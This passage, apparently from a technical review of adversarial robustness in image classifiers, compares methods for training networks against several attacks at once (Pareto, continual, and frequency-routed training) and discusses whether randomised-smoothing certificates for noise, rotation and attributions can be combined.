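The warm-started network keeps 56% of its clean accuracy under PGD, the same as with noise training, and 95% after rotation, compared with 99% for rotation training. It nearly matches both specialists by this measure, so the conflict almost disappears. However, its clean accuracy is only 66.6%, compared with 92.9% for ordinary training. The ratio also makes weak classifiers look better than they are, because the images they still get right tend to be easy ones. Training on both noise and rotation at full strength gives the highest PGD ratio in the table, although the warm-started network is more accurate on all three tests.

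CuSP combines noise and rotation in training, but the table reports accuracy under each separately, so it doesn't show how the network would do against the affine attack. The rotations are also random, so 63.0% is an average, and accuracy under the worst rotation of each image would be lower.

### Pareto Adversarial Training

The warm-started network dominates the network trained at full strength, meaning it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. In other comparisons, neither network dominates. For example, a network trained with a CuSP schedule that widened rotations from 30 to 60 to 180 degrees reached 38.6% accuracy under PGD but only 53.3% after rotation. The classifiers that no other classifier dominates form the Pareto front, and choosing among them means deciding how much accuracy of one kind to give up for another.

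Sun and colleagues try to find this front by adjusting the weights of four losses during training. L₀ is the loss on clean images, and L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the losses under PGD noise, flow-based warps, and rotation and translation. Each loss has a weight α. The upper level of the method is ordinary training on the weighted sum:

min over θ of Σᵢ αᵢ E[Lᵢ]

The lower level chooses the weights:

min over α of Σᵢ Σⱼ E[ (αᵢLᵢ − αⱼLⱼ)² ]

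The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, and the weighted sum of the three attack losses must equal a chosen number r. For each batch of images, the computer updates the network once, then solves for new weights using averages over recent batches.

Suppose the four losses are steady at 0.5, 2, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.5, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.125 make every weighted loss 0.25, so the differences are zero and r is 0.75. A higher r requires more weight on the attacks. Max training does nearly the opposite of this balancing, because it puts all the weight on the largest loss. Sun and colleagues show that as the noise budget grows, max training becomes almost the same as training on PGD alone. They also prove, under standard conditions, that the solution of max training is a stationary point of some weighted average of the losses, meaning that small changes to the network bring no first-order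 improvement in that average. The schemes therefore differ mainly in how they set the weights.

The experiments use values of r from 2.2 to 6.0. Because the weights add up to 1, the condition can hold only if at least one attack has an average loss of r or more. Assigning equal probability to ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3, so the code probably scales the losses in a way the formula leaves out.

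With the standard training attacks, the gain over avg training was small. On CIFAR-10, the scores rose from 49.7% to 51.7% under PGD, from 79.9% to 80.4% under warps and from 65.0% to 66.4% under rotation and translation. On Caltech-256, the PGD score rose by 4.9 points, but the rotation score fell by 3.7 points to 50.0%, about the same as an ordinary network's.

The method helped much more when the noise in training was too strong. Sun and colleagues raised the PGD budget to 16/255 on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy under avg training dropped to 56.4%. The paper's scores count only images that a network classified correctly beforehand, so multiplying by clean accuracy gives approximate accuracy on all test images:

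| Training | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under flow-based warps | Under rotation and translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.4% | 1% | 9% | 52% |
| Avg | 56.4% | 36% | 46% | 29% |
| Pareto, r = 3.5 | 82.6% | 44% | 66% | 55% |
| Pareto, r = 3.7 | 79.7% | 47% | 62% | 54% |
| Pareto, r = 4.0 | 71.7% | 45% | 58% | 43% |
| Pareto, r = 4.2 | 61.5% | 40% | 51% | 32% |

When accuracy is measured on all images, Pareto training with r = 3.7 beats avg training by at least 10 points on every test. It also dominates the networks with r = 4.0 and 4.2, so those two would not belong on the Pareto front, although r = 4.0 has the highest total in the paper. The last column is less reliable than the others because gradient searches can miss harmful rotations.

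### Adding new attacks later

Retraining from scratch whenever a new attack appears takes a lot of computation. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tuned an existing network. They first trained it on CIFAR-10 against ℓ2 noise, then against flow-based warps, ℓ∞ noise and colour changes in turn. When each step used only the newest attack, the network lost much of its robustness to earlier ones. Training on warps cut accuracy under ℓ2 noise from 69.7% to 45.5%, and clean accuracy from 91.2% to 80.9%. Training on ℓ∞ noise then cut accuracy under warps from 54.5% to 11.2%.

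Their remedy penalises how far an attack can move the network's logits. If neither of two attacks can move the logits far, the loss under each stays close to the clean loss, so the two losses are also close to each other. With the penalty, the same two steps cut accuracy under ℓ2 noise from 69.8% to 62.2%, and accuracy under warps from 61.5% to 47.3%. Dai and colleagues got better final results by also replaying the older attacks during fine-tuning. The table compares that version with training from scratch on all four attacks.

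| Training | Clean accuracy | Average over the four attacks | All four attacks | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 84.3% | 54.2% | 37.4% | 61 hours |
| Avg | 87.8% | 54.5% | 30.4% | 52 hours |
| One random attack per batch | 86.3% | 54.3% | 30.8% | 13 hours |
| Fine-tuning with penalty and replay | 87.6% | 58.9% | 34.9% | 27 hours |

Fine-tuning gave the best average and took less than half as long as max training, but the max-trained classifier withstood all four attacks on more images. On CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, training from scratch did better than fine-tuning.

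The penalty also seemed to protect against warps before the network had trained on any. Adding it to the initial ℓ2 training raised accuracy under warps from 2.1% to 48.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.2% to 89.4%. In a separate experiment with the penalty at half strength, accuracy under warps rose only from 0.8% to 17.4%. Dai and colleagues checked the noise results with AutoAttack, but they searched for warps with 20 gradient steps, so a stronger search might find more errors. Training on ℓ∞ noise alone left only 6.3% accuracy under these warps. So the strong protection against warps that Sun and colleagues found after PGD training depends on the size of the warps or the strength of the attack.

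Choosing the right attacks to train on could also reduce the computation needed. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* reports that training on Gabor noise, a striped pattern, improved robustness to several kinds of pixel noise and to elastic warps, while training on ℓ1 noise improved robustness to geometric changes. Training on JPEG compression did the most harm to robustness against other attacks.

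### Sending each attack to its own part of the network

*TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) describes a method close to the shortcut with black corners. A small classifier predicts which group of attacks an image belongs to, and several layers of the main network then process the image with filters reserved for that group. Attacks are grouped by the frequencies they change. Pixel noise, for example, mostly alters fine detail, while colour attacks alter broad areas.

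The table compares TaFD with avg training on five attacks, which include flow-based warps but no rotations or shifts of the whole image. The overall average also covers ℓ2 noise and an attack that searches for realistic-looking variations of the image.

| Dataset and network | Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ noise | Flow-based warps | Colour changes | Average of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
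| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | Avg | 92.1% | 19.5% | 40.6% | 59.8% | 47.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | TaFD | 93.5% | 33.3% | 41.1% | 67.5% | 53.6% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileViT | Avg | 77.0% | 39.4% | 19.4% | 28.9% | 38.8% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileViT | TaFD | 90.2% | 32.8% | 38.4% | 51.5% | 50.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | Avg | 68.5% | 8.4% | 20.5% | 24.2% | 23.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | TaFD | 73.4% | 15.2% | 22.2% | 34.0% | 28.8% |

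Separate filters raised the average in every case without reducing clean accuracy. The ResNets' gains came mainly from noise and colour, while their accuracy under warps hardly changed, so they are weak evidence about the conflict between noise and spatial changes. For MobileViT, a small network that combines convolutions with a transformer, accuracy under warps doubled but accuracy under ℓ∞ noise fell. The paper doesn't report the share of images classified correctly under all five attacks. For the first TaFD network, that share can't exceed 33.3%, its accuracy under ℓ∞ noise.

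An attacker might try to send an image to the wrong filters. Xie and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 with noise and colour attacks. For ℓ∞ noise, their attack made the small classifier wrong almost every time, but the main network's accuracy did not fall. They argue that noise has to resemble another kind of attack to fool the small classifier, which makes it less harmful. The attack may instead have had poor gradients to follow, because choosing one set of filters is an abrupt step that the attack can only approximate with a smooth one. The affine attack would be a useful further test, because an image with both noise and movement fits neither group.

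Xie and colleagues also give a geometric reason for separating the filters. A classifier ignores tiny colour changes only if its input gradient is at right angles to every direction in which colour can change. If the direction that separates the classes has length 1 but only 0.8 of it lies outside the colour directions, the gradient must be 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as long in the ℓ2 norm to keep the same margin. A longer gradient makes noise more harmful. Very small shifts and rotations also move an image along a few directions, so the same reasoning might apply to them, but the theorem covers only colour and excludes the ℓ∞ budget.

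### Can separate guarantees be combined?

All these figures come from attacks, so a better attack could lower them. A certificate proves that no change within a limit can succeed. Randomised smoothing, a common way to obtain one, classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most frequent label. If that label leads by a large enough margin, a formula gives a radius within which no change to the image can alter it.

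Researchers have also developed certificates of robustness to geometric transformations. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) lists certified training for pixel noise and for geometric transformations as separate methods, and Kamath and colleagues cite work that uses randomised smoothing to certify robustness to image transformations.

*Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* applies smoothing to explanations. It averages the attribution map over random points in a ball of radius R around the image. Moving the image by a small amount gives a second ball that overlaps the first, and the overlap contributes equally to both averages. The paper's lower limit on the cosine similarity between the two average maps is

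‖h‖ / √( ‖h‖² + M² · (V_U / V_S)² )

where h is the average map of the original image, M limits the size of any single map, V_S is the volume of one ball and V_U is the volume that belongs to only one of the two balls.

For ℓ2 noise of 0.5 and a radius of 3.5, this gives a minimum cosine of 0.51 for an ordinary MNIST network and 0.64 for one trained for stable attributions. For an ordinary ImageNet network, it gives 0.30. These limits are weak, since at a cosine of 0.51 the attribution map can still turn by about 60 degrees. The noise is also small. Spread evenly over an MNIST image, it changes each pixel by 0.018, compared with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 0.3.

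The limits also don't follow from the stated assumptions. With 784 pixels, two balls of radius 3.5 whose centres are 0.5 apart share only about 5% of their volume. At the smallest radius in the experiments, 0.5, they share almost none. The average maps could then point in nearly opposite directions, whatever the maximum size of a single map, so the formula can't guarantee a positive cosine. In tests on 200,000 attacked MNIST images per setting, no map fell below the limit, which is evidence of stability under those attacks but not a certificate.

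Smoothing made the IG maps of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network harder to attack, raising their top-k intersection from 47% to 53% and Kendall's tau from 0.17 to 0.38. But it lowered the top-k intersection from 71% to 67% for a network trained with IG-NORM.

A valid attribution certificate would combine easily with a label certificate, because both concern the same noise. If the label is safe up to a radius of 0.5 and the map up to 0.3, both are safe up to 0.3. The map would have to explain the smoothed classifier, since that classifier's label is the certified one. This is straightforward for gradient maps, because when a classifier averages its class scores over noisy copies of an image, its gradient is the average of the gradients for those copies.

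Separate guarantees for noise and rotation do not cover an image that is both rotated and noisy, because one applies only to noisy upright images and the other only to rotated images without noise. The affine attack exploits this gap. One could close it by certifying robustness to noise around many rotated copies of the image. Suppose that every copy gets the same label and is safe against noise of up to 1.0, and that every rotation in between is within 0.4 of a checked copy. Noise of up to 0.6 is then safe at every angle. Even small rotations can move an image a long way in pixel distance, so this could require a very large number of copies.

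The joint-training experiments in this section measure the robustness of predicted labels, not the stability of explanations. Sun and colleagues come closest to covering all three properties. They test labels under noise, warps and rotations and compare saliency maps, but they don't attack the maps. A direct test would run an attribution attack on the CuSP networks, using both upright and rotated images. The result is hard to predict because adversarial training usually stabilises maps under attack, but the effect of rotation training on that stability is unknown.
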